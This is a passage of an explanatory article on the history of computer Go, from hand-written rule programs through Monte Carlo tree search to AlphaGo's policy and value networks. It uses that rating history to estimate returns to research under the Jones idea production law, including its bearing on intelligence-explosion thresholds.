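# Computer Go before and after AlphaGo as evidence on the returns to research

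## How the strength of Go programs and the returns to research are measured

Computer Go is the development of software that plays Go, a board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Programs have played Go since the late 1960s, but they improved slowly for almost four decades. Progress sped up after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method that evaluates moves by the results of many simulated games and runs more simulations on the promising ones. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the Google laboratory DeepMind, beat a professional player without a handicap. Within about two years, AlphaGo and its successors were stronger than the best human players.

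Economists who study innovation use "returns to research" to mean the progress that a given increase in research effort produces. Go is a useful case because its goal has stayed the same and players carefully record results. The record includes both a long period of slow improvement and a jump, meaning a gain within a short time that is far larger than the earlier yearly gains. Estimating returns from this record requires a measure of how well a program plays and another that relates its progress to the research effort behind it.

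### Strength in Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture an opponent's stone or connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points.

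Go has simple rules, but for a long time computers played it badly. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that a Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, against 35 and 80 in chess. That gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences of play in Go and 10^123 in chess. No computer can search that many sequences in either game, so size alone does not explain why computers mastered chess so much earlier. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the resulting position with a formula based largely on a count of the pieces. A similar count does not work in Go, because all stones are alike and the worth of a group depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may remain unclear for dozens of moves. Silver and colleagues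 report that researchers believed scoring Go positions was intractable, and the standard chess search method had not worked for Go.

Go players who are beginners rank near 30 kyu and count down towards 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks then rise to 7 dan. Each amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board at the start, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, with steps of perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone, and the whole professional range spans only two or three stones. Until 2015 no program had beaten a professional on the full board without handicap stones, so much of the older record of people against programs consists of how many stones the program needed.

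The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, replaces ranks with numbers. The gap between two players' ratings, D, predicts the share of games that the stronger one wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a gap of 230 points, D/400 is 0.575, 10^(−0.575) is about 0.27, and P is 1/1.27, or 79%. Silver and colleagues give the same figure and say the gap is roughly one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server. A gap of 460 points gives 93%. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged. Players with the same rating can have quite different strengths if they belong to pools that never play each other.

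One Go rank is worth more Elo points at higher levels of play, because stronger players are more consistent. The official rating system of the European Go Federation (EGF) sets 1 dan at 2100 points and spaces amateur ranks 100 points apart. In the EGF table, a player around 20 kyu, at the bottom of the scale, wins 38% of games against someone 100 points stronger. A 1 dan wins 27%, and a player rated 2700, at the border between amateur and professional, wins 19%. On the ordinary Elo scale in the formula above, one rank is therefore worth about 87 points at the bottom, 174 at 1 dan and 248 at 2700. A program that gained exactly one rank every year would show accelerating gains in Elo, so whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on which scale is plotted.

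EGF counts a handicap of H stones as 100 × (H − 0.5) rating points. It subtracts 0.5 because the first "stone" is only the right to move first without giving komi, which is worth about half a move. If a player rated 1850 takes five stones against one rated 2400, the handicap offsets 450 points of the 550-point gap, and the remaining 100 points leave the weaker player about a 25% chance of winning.

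Go ratings have two recurring defects. The first is that the scale can drift as players join, leave and improve. In April 2021 Lorenz Trippel, in an email posted under *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, told the federation's members that European ratings and ranks had deflated and that a new formula would replace the old one, which produced the figures above. Such drift also affects the rating of any program rated against human players. The second defect is that ratings become imprecise when results are lopsided. A program that wins 98 games out of 100 against a rival is rated about 676 points higher, and one more win would raise the gap to 798. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the weaker side handicap stones until the games are close, as Silver and colleagues did when they gave some of AlphaGo's opponents four.

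### From strength to software efficiency

A Go program's Elo rating depends on the computer it runs on as well as on the program itself. The same program plays better on a faster machine or with more time per move. Measuring the returns to research therefore requires isolating the part of the gain that came from the program. The usual measure is software efficiency, written A, which is how much less computing power a newer program needs than an older one to reach the same strength. If this year's program matches last year's with a tenth of the computing power, A has risen tenfold.

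Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, built such a series for Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess engine. They converted its Elo gains since 2013 into the speed-up that would have produced the same gain. Doing this for Go requires separate measurements. Putting Elo directly into a growth equation would make little sense because its zero is arbitrary, so the same 100-point gain could count as 10% growth (1000 to 1100) or 5% growth (2000 to 2100). Their test for choosing the right quantity is that A should be something one expects to eventually grow exponentially when research input grows exponentially.

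Efficiency is still a simplification, because any single number for A depends on the strength at which one compares programs and on how one counts their computing power. A new method may save a great deal of computing on long searches and almost none on short ones, so the gain varies with playing strength. A Go program that learns uses computing power in both training and play, and its developers can use less in one by using more in the other.

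### The Jones law and the naive estimate

An idea production function is an equation that gives the growth of A from research input, written I, and from the level that A has already reached. The best-known version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, for instance 0.2 for 20% a year, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, since doubling I multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, and with λ = 0, extra effort makes no difference. The exponent β determines how past progress affects later progress. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth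 rate that the same researchers achieve by 2^(−β), so a positive β means that ideas get harder to find, and a negative β means that early discoveries make later ones easier.

For technology in the economy at large, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. With those values, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 68%, while doubling the technology level cuts it by 81%. The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that keeping the density of computer chips on its doubling schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

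Research input, I, is hard to measure because it is unclear whose work to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a chess engine one could count only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who does research on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts near zero, and faster growth in I lowers the estimate of what each unit of effort achieved.

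The returns to research follow from the law when both quantities grow steadily, A at the rate g_A and I at the rate g_I. The left side is then constant, so the product A^(−β) I^λ must be constant too. Its logarithm, −β ln A + λ ln I, does not change over time, and differentiating it gives

λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The ratio r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research input along such a path. For the United States economy between 1948 and 2014, Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41% a year by research input growth of 5.15% a year. This gives an r of about 0.27, so research input has to double between three and four times for productivity to double once.

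Dividing measured growth rates in this way, over the years the data cover, gives what economists call a naive estimate. It needs only the start and end of each series, so people use it where data are thin. Its weakness is that it assumes steady growth. Erdil and colleagues and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) both solve the Jones law and show that A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research, the running total of I^λ. A team of constant size therefore keeps making progress, but over any period of constant effort the naive estimate divides by zero, whatever the true r is.

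A made-up case shows the size of the error when effort does grow. Let λ and β both equal 1, so that the true r is 1, and let research input grow at 10% a year in a young field where A is at first growing at 100% a year. After five years A has risen about 7.5-fold, an average continuous growth rate of 40%, so the naive estimate is 4. Over fifty years the estimate falls to about 1.5, so it approaches the true value only slowly as the field matures.

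The naive estimate also differs from the fitted one on real data. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, and the number of tests its developers ran, which is the measure of input, grew by 23% a year, so the naive estimate is 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the full series, they got 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. They also show that the naive estimate does better when inputs rise without interruption and λ is large, but nobody knows beforehand whether λ is large.

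If A and I both grow at constant rates, the data determine the ratio r but not β and λ separately, because many pairs of values fit equally well. In the American productivity data, the correlation between the two series is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues estimate that, as a result, about 67 yearly observations give only as much information for distinguishing β from λ as about three would. A history in which progress and effort diverge is more informative, provided that the same law held throughout.

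### What "constant returns" can mean

People use "constant returns" for different claims about this law. Sometimes they mean that research productivity, the growth that a given number of researchers achieves, never falls, which means β = 0 in the equation. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model assumes this, along with λ = 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every case they studied. If β were zero, r would have no finite value, because its formula divides by β.

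"Constant returns" can also mean r = 1, where A doubles each time research input doubles on a steady path. Research productivity can still fall steeply in this case. For example, if λ and β are both 1, a field whose A has risen tenfold needs ten times as many researchers to keep A growing at the same rate.

The value r = 1 gets attention because, in the Jones law, it is the threshold for accelerating growth when software supplies its own research input. Suppose that AI systems have taken over the work of improving AI software and that the stock of computers stays fixed. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. Substituting that into the Jones law gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ exceeds β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, a process often called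 an intelligence explosion. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through the case of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, where every doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The threshold depends on the assumptions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that if research also needs computing power that extra AI labour cannot replace, an r above 1 is not enough, and growth speeds up without limit only if β is negative. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds a separate condition on how much the capability of the AI researchers improves. Whether real software meets even the simple threshold is unsettled, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive. Go programs do no research on Go programs, so an r above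 1 for Go would describe how productive the human developers were and would not imply runaway progress.

The Go record can best test a different claim, that θ, β and λ keep the same values over the whole history. Such a law can have any r. Analysts assume fixed parameters whenever they fit one equation to several decades of data or carry an estimate from the past into the future. Under that assumption, the growth rate of A can change only because research input changed or because A reached a new level. If A leaps within a couple of years and measured input does not, there are three possible explanations. The count of researchers may have missed relevant work done elsewhere, such as on neural networks. Chance may have played a part, which versions of the law with random jumps allow for. Or the parameters may have changed when programmers moved to a new paradigm, a family of programs that share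 one basic way of judging positions. Go programs changed paradigm twice, from hand-written rules to random simulations and then to trained networks.

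## Ratings and match results of Go programs, 1968 to 2015

### Hand-written rules and the Ing Cup

Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first Go program, in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, it could just beat a beginner. Jon Ryder's program of 1971 lost to a novice, and Jon Diamond's program, written at London University, played at about 20 to 25 kyu in 1973. In 1978 Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox reported that a program they had begun in 1972 had beaten a 22 kyu player. Firmer evidence from those years is scarce because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no rank.

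For almost four decades, the strongest programs judged positions by rules that people wrote by hand. A typical program held a database of many thousands of patterns, such as standard corner sequences, and considered moves that matched one of them. Building the database could take expert players many years. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) describes how Many Faces of Go, a commercial program by David Fotland, combined patterns with search. The program first ran small searches, each confined to one part of the board, to determine whether a group of stones would live or die. It then searched moves on the whole board and used the results of the local searches to score the resulting positions.

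The best record of how these programs did against people comes from the Ing Cup, an annual computer championship that a Taiwanese foundation sponsored from the mid-1980s until 2000. The winning program then played three young trainees, usually about as strong as a 6-dan amateur, and won a prize if it beat two of them at a set handicap. The foundation paid each prize once and then moved on to the next, smaller handicap. According to Nick Wedd's website computer-go.info, which lists the public matches between people and programs, Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991, and HandTalk won the 15- and 13-stone prizes in 1995 and the 11-stone prize in 1997. Many Faces of Go, Go4++ and Wulu tried for the next prize, at nine stones, in 1998, 1999 and 2000 respectively, and each lost all three games.

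Wedd converts such results into ranks in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He subtracts the number of handicap stones, minus 0.5, from the human player's rank. He counts a 1-dan professional as 6⅓ amateur dan and adds a third of a rank for each further professional grade, so a 9-dan professional counts as 9 dan. By this method, Goliath was at 12 or 13 kyu in 1991 and HandTalk at 5 or 6 kyu in 1997, a gain of about seven ranks in six years. The trainees varied in strength, though. Goliath's opponents in 1991 were 5 dan, while in 1993 HandTalk lost two of three games at 15 stones to 12-year-olds who were only 3 dan.

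Other games from the same years give a far lower figure. In July 1997 Janice Kim, a 1-dan professional, gave HandTalk a 25-stone handicap and won by a few points. Four months later HandTalk won its 11-stone prize against players almost as strong as she was, so the two results differ by about 14 ranks. In August 1998 the 6-dan amateur Martin Müller gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won by six points, a few months before the program won that year's Ing Cup. Müller (2001), in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, blames the loss on the program's habit of fighting a stronger player on even terms when slow, safe moves would have kept much of its lead. He captured one of its last large groups by exploiting a link between two areas that each looked safe separately, a kind of link that separate local searches miss.

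Jean-loup Gailly, who was only a 5 kyu amateur, also beat HandTalk repeatedly. Müller (2003), in *Computer Go Game Records*, lists his wins at handicaps of 12, 13 and 14 stones. Wedd adds a 1998 win at 17 stones, though elsewhere he gives the handicap as 20. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that competed for the prize. Wedd thinks it mattered more that Gailly had spent many games finding the program's weaknesses. He estimates that such practice can improve a person's results by nine stones or more, which is larger than the whole measured gain of the 1990s. The Ing results therefore show how programs did against people who had not practised against them, and a programmer could improve those results without removing the faults that a regular opponent would find.

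Progress then nearly stopped. The best programs with hand-written rules reached about 5 kyu on the KGS server, roughly the level that HandTalk's 1997 prize implies. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, by the Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, describes progress over the whole period up to 2006 as "a snail's pace". Wedd dates the slowest progress to between about 2000 and 2006. Faster computers did not help, because these programs could not use the extra processing power to find better moves.

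Gains in software efficiency are hard to measure when an old program plays no better on a faster machine. No amount of computing power brings the old program up to a newer program's level, so the gain measured at that level has no finite value.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The method that ended the stall began with using random games to judge positions. The program plays a position out to the end thousands of times with random moves and counts how often each side wins. If Black wins 70% of these games, Black is probably ahead. Gobble, the first Go program to do this, played at only about 25 kyu, but Bruno Bouzy's Indigo, which added pattern knowledge to the random games, won bronze medals at the Computer Olympiads of 2004 and 2006. Simulation alone overrates moves that set easily avoided traps, because it assumes the opponent replies at random.

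Monte Carlo tree search corrects this by remembering what happened in earlier simulations. The program stores a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move, and for every move it records how many simulations have passed through it and what share of them Black won. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising recorded moves, for both players, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
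2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there it plays the game to the end with fast, partly random moves. This part is called a playout.
4. **Back-up.** It adds the result to the record of every move in the tree that the game passed through.

The program repeats the cycle until its time runs out, then plays the move with the best record. It chooses the opponent's replies in the same way, so it favors a trap less once its simulations have found a good answer to it.

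What counts as "most promising" matters a great deal. A program that always followed the move with the best record would abandon a good move after one or two unlucky playouts. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the standard solution, UCT, in 2006. It adds a bonus to moves that the program has rarely tried:

score = Q + c √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the player to move's win rate in simulations that tried the move, n is the number of those simulations, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favors moves it has tried less often. The program picks the move with the highest score.

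Suppose that c is 0.6 and that a position has had 100 simulations, divided among three moves. Move X has won 36 of 60, move Y 15 of 30, and move Z 4 of 10. Their win rates are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and their bonuses are 0.17, 0.24 and 0.41, so their scores are 0.77, 0.74 and 0.81. The program therefore tries Z next, although Z has the lowest win rate. If that simulation is a loss, Z's score falls to 0.75 and the program tries X next. If it is a win, Z's score rises to 0.84 and the program tries Z again.

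Over many simulations, the search explores mostly the good moves, so the tree grows deep along them and stays shallow elsewhere. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the recorded values approach those of perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit. With this method, more computing power made a Go program stronger. MoGo, one of the first programs to use UCT, gained about 100 Elo points on a 13×13 board with each doubling of simulations.

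### From Crazy Stone to Zen

Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone was the first Go program to use Monte Carlo tree search, with its own rule for selecting which moves to explore. In 2006 it passed 1800 Elo on the Computer Go Server (CGOS), where programs play one another around the clock. This rating equalled those of GnuGo and Many Faces of Go, which were built on years of hand-entered knowledge. Crazy Stone also won that year's Computer Olympiad on the small 9×9 board. MoGo, from a French team, then used UCT in place of Coulom's selection rule.

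Later gains came largely from two kinds of improvement. One was to make playouts more sensible. At each turn, MoGo's playouts tried a short list of rules in order. They first tried to save any stones that the opponent's last move threatened to capture, then to play next to that move if a simple pattern fit there, then to capture something, and otherwise played at random. The second version of Crazy Stone learned its patterns from games between strong human players. Coulom treated each human move as a contest in which the chosen pattern had beaten all the other available patterns, and he used these contests to compute an Elo rating for each pattern. Playouts then picked moves with a probability proportional to the pattern's strength.

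A stronger playout does not always make a stronger program. Gelly and Silver report that programmers often could not predict which playout rules would work well inside the search. The programmers of Erica, which won the 19×19 Olympiad in 2010, dealt with this by tuning 2,000 playout settings so that the average playout result came close to the evaluation from a much deeper search.

The other improvement, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), made better use of each simulation. Plain tree search learns about a move in a given position only from simulations that play it there at once. RAVE also counts every simulation in which the same player makes that move later in the game, on the assumption that a good point on the board usually stays good for a while. This gives a rough estimate of every move after a handful of simulations. The estimate is often wrong, since a nearby exchange can make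 a move pointless or urgent, so MoGo blended it with the ordinary win rate and gave it a weight of

w = √(k / (3N + k))

With k set to 1,000, the weight is 1 at the start, one half after 1,000 simulations of the position and 0.18 after 10,000.

Gelly and Silver tested versions of MoGo in matches of 2,300 games against GnuGo on the 9×9 board, with 3,000 simulations for each MoGo move. MoGo won 24% of the games with UCT alone and between 50% and 60% with RAVE. When they also gave each new position starting values that another program had learned from self-play, it won 69%. Going from 24% to 69% against the same opponent is a gain of about 340 Elo points. Raising the number of simulations from 3,000 to 10,000 increased MoGo's CGOS rating by 150 points, or about 86 points per doubling. If plain UCT gained at the same rate, it would need about four more doublings, or about 15 times as many simulations,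 to match the version that won 69%.

Controlled comparisons like this, which can be converted directly into software efficiency, are rare in Go before AlphaGo. This one covers a single program on the small board and ignores any extra time the additions took per simulation. Even so, two ideas, both in use by February 2007, produced a gain on the order of tenfold, which is much faster progress than in the preceding decade.

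MoGo and Crazy Stone reached ratings of about 2500 on CGOS in 2007, and by 2010 the best 9×9 programs were at 2700. One of these was Many Faces of Go, which had gained 900 points since Fotland added the new search to his old patterns. On the full board, MoGo held a rank of 2 kyu on KGS in 2007. Zen, which combined RAVE with more elaborate Go knowledge, became the first program to keep a dan rank there, and was ranked 4 dan when Gelly and Silver wrote in 2011. In *The grand challenge of computer Go*, Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues (2012) wrote that such programs played at "human-master levels" and were beginning to challenge top professionals. That was fair for the 9×9 board, where MoGo had beaten professionals in even games, but professionals were still giving programs handicaps on the full board.

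The table below gives a selection of the programs' handicap wins, with ranks from Wedd's conversion.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Stones | Implied rank | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1991 | Goliath | 5-dan amateurs | 17 | 12–13 kyu | not recorded |
| Nov 1995 | HandTalk | youth champions, about 6 dan | 13 | 7–8 kyu | not recorded |
| Nov 1997 | HandTalk | trainees, about 6 dan | 11 | 5–6 kyu | not recorded |
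| Aug 2008 | MoGo | 8-dan professional | 9 | 1 kyu | 3,200 cores |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | 4-dan professional | 7 | 1 dan | 8 cores |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | 9-dan professional | 4 | 5–6 dan | 22 cores |
| Mar 2013 | Crazy Stone | 9-dan professional | 4 | 5–6 dan | not recorded |
| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | 9-dan professional | 4 | 5–6 dan | not recorded |
| Mar 2015 | DolBaram | 9-dan professional | 4 | 5–6 dan | not recorded |

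Handicaps alone do not measure software progress, because the programs ran on different hardware, as the last column shows. MoGo won at nine stones on a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each. Less than four years later, Zen won at four stones on a cluster of four personal computers. By rank alone, the programs gained five stones, but Zen used less than a hundredth of the cores, so the software must have improved by more than that. It is hard to tell how much more, because core counts ignore processor speed and a search spread over many machines wastes part of their power.

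The conversion is also rough. Myungwan Kim, the professional who lost to MoGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap, judged the program to be 2 or 3 dan, two or three ranks above the figure in the table.

### Grace's estimate of one stone a year

Katja Grace collected most of this evidence shortly before neural networks arrived. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), she concludes that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. She drew on the Ing Cup challenges, Zen's rating history on KGS, the ranks of programs that entered KGS tournaments between 2005 and 2013, and a list on the Go wiki Sensei's Library of the dates when programs first held each rank for 20 rated games in a row. For the years before KGS, she used retrospective guesses by Fotland and by contributors to Sensei's Library. Programs in the Ing challenges improved in jumps, averaging slightly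 under one stone a year, and Zen gained close to one dan a year.

Go programs improved much faster after 2006 than before. If they stood at about 22 kyu in 1973 and 5 kyu in 2006, they gained 17 ranks in 33 years, or about one every two years. Between 2006 and 2012 they rose from 5 kyu to 6 dan on KGS, a gain of ten ranks in six years. An average of one rank a year over the whole period is arithmetically reasonable, but programs improved at that rate in few of those years.

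Grace also estimated that better hardware accounted for around half of the progress. Her evidence came from two experiments, from 2008 and 2011, in which programs played with successive doublings of their computing power. Each doubling added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, so a program had about a 65% chance of beating itself on half the computing power. All the programs in those experiments used Monte Carlo simulation, so the result can't be extended to the years before 2006, when extra processing power did little. Nearly all of the slow progress in those years should be credited to software.

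Even for the later years, hardware's share of the progress depends on how fast the computers improved. Near 1 dan, one rank is worth about 174 Elo points on the European scale. If computing power doubled every two years, as Wedd assumes, hardware contributed about 50 points a year, less than a third of a rank. It contributed half of the progress only if the machines running Go programs doubled in power roughly every 14 months. That is possible, since several teams moved from single computers to clusters, but Grace had no record of the hardware behind most of the ratings.

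At 100 points per doubling, software efficiency grew by about 80% a year if hardware supplied half of a yearly stone, and by about 140% if it supplied less than a third. The published series supports no other growth rates for A before AlphaGo, and both rates assume a gain of one stone a year.

Grace gave several warnings about her data. Programs on KGS could run on any hardware and tended to use better machines for important competitions. Fotland said the early estimates were poor. Large handicaps made matches with people hard to interpret. She also cautioned that progress can slow on one measure and accelerate on another. Her study mostly measures output because she found it harder to establish how much work people had put in. She reasoned that the number of people working on a problem probably stays fairly stable over a few years, so one can tentatively attribute a sudden gain to something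 else. For Go after 2006, that assumption needs checking against counts of developers.

Seven years later, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) examined how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. She wrote it for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. She dated the first program to 1968, beginner level to some time before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Programs therefore took less than 19 years to reach beginner level and more than 30 to get from there to superhuman play.

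She said that she had not looked closely at the early programs, and the starting date is the weak point of her estimate. If Zobrist's program could already beat a beginner, programs took nearly 50 years to go from beginner to top professional level. Progress was slow either way, and most of it came before 2015. By 2012 programs had climbed about 35 ranks from 30 kyu and were around three ranks below the top professionals, if Wedd is right that those professionals play at 9 amateur dan.

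### The slowdown after 2012

Zen first held 3 dan on KGS in August 2010. *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, announced its rise to 5 dan the following June. By March 2012, Zen had won 62% of 58 rated games at 6 dan, according to *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). It had gained three ranks in 19 months, but the next two took more than four years. *Zen gets 8 dan on KGS, while CrazyStone run on phone get* (2016) reported its rise to 8 dan in June 2016. Even after accounting for the greater Elo value of the higher ranks, Zen's yearly gain fell by a factor of about three and a half.

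The handicap matches are consistent with this pattern. In March of every year from 2012 to 2015, a program given four stones beat a 9-dan professional. In March 2015, DolBaram did so against Cho Chikun, but Crazy Stone lost to him with three stones. Results in games without a handicap were much the same. The German 6-dan amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. Those two matches are among the better comparisons in the record because the opponent, server and format stayed the same, although the program changed.

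Apart from one doubtful case, the first three-stone win by a program over a 9-dan professional came in March 2016, when Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi. The British Go Association says that Zen beat a top professional with three stones in June 2013, but Wedd lists that opponent as a 9-dan player on Tygem, an online server, which is not the same as a professional 9 dan.

A plateau of this kind may be weak evidence, because each yearly exhibition was only a game or two and a player who is a full rank weaker still wins about a quarter of the time. At one event in 2012, according to Fuego's *Exhibition Games*, the program beat a 6-dan amateur with two handicap stones and lost badly to a 9-dan professional who gave it six. Under Wedd's conversion, the win suggests a rank of at least 4 or 5 dan and the loss a rank of at most 3 or 4 dan. The Association also says it is unclear how seriously professionals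 took these games.

Server ranks are based on many more games, but those games were fast, sometimes at 15 seconds a move, and a program's operator had some control over whom it played. In 2016 one of Zen's accounts resigned immediately whenever an opponent asked for five or more handicap stones, and those games did not count towards its rank. The record for 2014 and 2015 is especially thin, with no dated account of the highest rank a program held on KGS. Hardware also varied. Every program in a 9×9 event in November 2014 ran on a laptop, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors eleven months later.

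Server ranks, handicap games and games without a handicap all point to slower progress after 2012, although each measure has different faults. The Jones law predicts such a slowdown when β is positive and effort does not grow fast enough. In that case, programmers had already made the large gains from tree search, and the remaining gains took more work. The same slowdown would appear if the method were nearing a limit that more work could not overcome. The ratings are consistent with both explanations, but any extrapolation from them depends heavily on which one is correct.

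### Neural networks before AlphaGo

Programmers had tried neural networks in Go long before 2014. NeuroGo, which learned from self-play to predict which player would end up with each point, won silver in 9×9 Go at the 2003 Olympiad and had a single-digit kyu rank. By 2014, programmers could use large convolutional networks, which researchers had developed mainly to recognise images and which ran well on graphics processors.

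In December 2014 two groups published neural networks that chose Go moves without search. Clark and Storkey published first, and Maddison and colleagues at DeepMind released a stronger network ten days later. Both networks were trained to predict the moves in games between strong human players. The DeepMind network predicted 55.2% of moves correctly, more than any earlier predictor. Alex Irpan, who had spent two semesters studying Monte Carlo tree search, wrote in January 2016 that the network's speed had impressed him most, because it chose a move in a few milliseconds while other programs searched for about five seconds.

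These networks were weaker than the best existing programs. Silver and colleagues later reported that the best network trained only on human games won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, and 12% against Fuego. That puts it about 360 Elo points below Pachi, a small gap for a player that does not look ahead. At the end of their paper, Maddison and colleagues briefly tried using such a network to guide a tree search. They showed that it helped, but the network was too slow for a search that ran hundreds of thousands of playouts per move.

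Facebook's researchers were also developing a Go program, DarkForest, and updated their paper on it the day before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Wedd lists no public match between DarkForest and a person in 2015, so its strength in that year is uncertain. In March 2016 it finished second to Zen in a Japanese computer tournament. Both programs then played Kobayashi with a three-stone handicap, and only Zen won.

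## What AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero changed, and the tests of each component

AlphaGo got around the slowness of DeepMind's 2014 network by using slow, accurate networks to evaluate only a limited number of positions and a fast, crude policy to play out the rest of each game. Monte Carlo tree search combined the results.

### How DeepMind trained the networks

A policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first policy network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. Training adjusted the network's weights to raise the probability of the move the human had chosen in each position, and took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The version that AlphaGo used in matches predicted 55.4% of human moves in games it had not seen, about the same as DeepMind's 2014 network.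 Silver and colleagues also trained a much simpler policy for the playouts that looked only at small local patterns. It predicted 24.2% of moves but took two microseconds to choose one, compared with three milliseconds for the network.

The second step used self-play. DeepMind copied the policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the procedure made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less probable. Varying the opponents kept the network from learning only how to beat its latest version. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network had won 11% against Pachi, so the new one had gained about 660 Elo points over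 it.

The third step produced a value network, which takes a position and estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but it memorised the results of particular games, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and took a single position from each. With this data the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by the value network came close in accuracy to averaging many playouts by the self-play policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

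### How the networks entered the search

AlphaGo's search followed the usual cycle of selection, expansion, simulation and back-up, but the networks changed two of the steps. In selection, the program chose the move with the highest value of

score = Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Q, n, N and c mean the same as in UCT, except that Q is now an average result between −1 and +1. The new term, P, is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. DeepMind set c to 5.

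Suppose a position has had 100 simulations, so √N is 10. A move with a probability of 40% that has already had 59 simulations gets a bonus of 5 × 0.4 × 10 / 60, or 0.33. An untried move with a probability of 5% gets 2.5, so the search will try it almost at once. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.05, and its bonus would reach 0.4 only after 6,400 simulations of the position. Under plain UCT the bonus of an untried move is unlimited, so the search has to try each of the 250 or so legal moves at least once. Crazy Stone and other programs had already used learned patterns to narrow the search to plausible moves, and the policy network did this far better.

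The other change came when a simulation reached the edge of the tree. AlphaGo evaluated the position there in two ways and combined them:

V = (1 − λ) v + λ z

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one fast playout, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. With λ at 0.5, the setting that worked best, a position counted as −0.3 if the network rated it 0.4 and the playout ended in a loss. For each move in the tree, the search averaged the values of the positions reached through it, and AlphaGo then played the move it had simulated most often.

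A network evaluation still took much longer than a playout, so AlphaGo continued its search while the networks ran. Ordinary processors handled the tree and the playouts while graphics processors evaluated queued positions. The program sent a position to the policy network only after about 40 simulations had reached it, and used a pattern-based substitute until the network returned a result.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one. The self-play network helped indirectly, because a value network trained on its games worked better than one trained on games by the human-imitating network. AlphaGo also left out RAVE and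 the opening book, and its playouts used less hand-made Go knowledge than those of the best existing programs.

### The tournament and the match with Fan Hui

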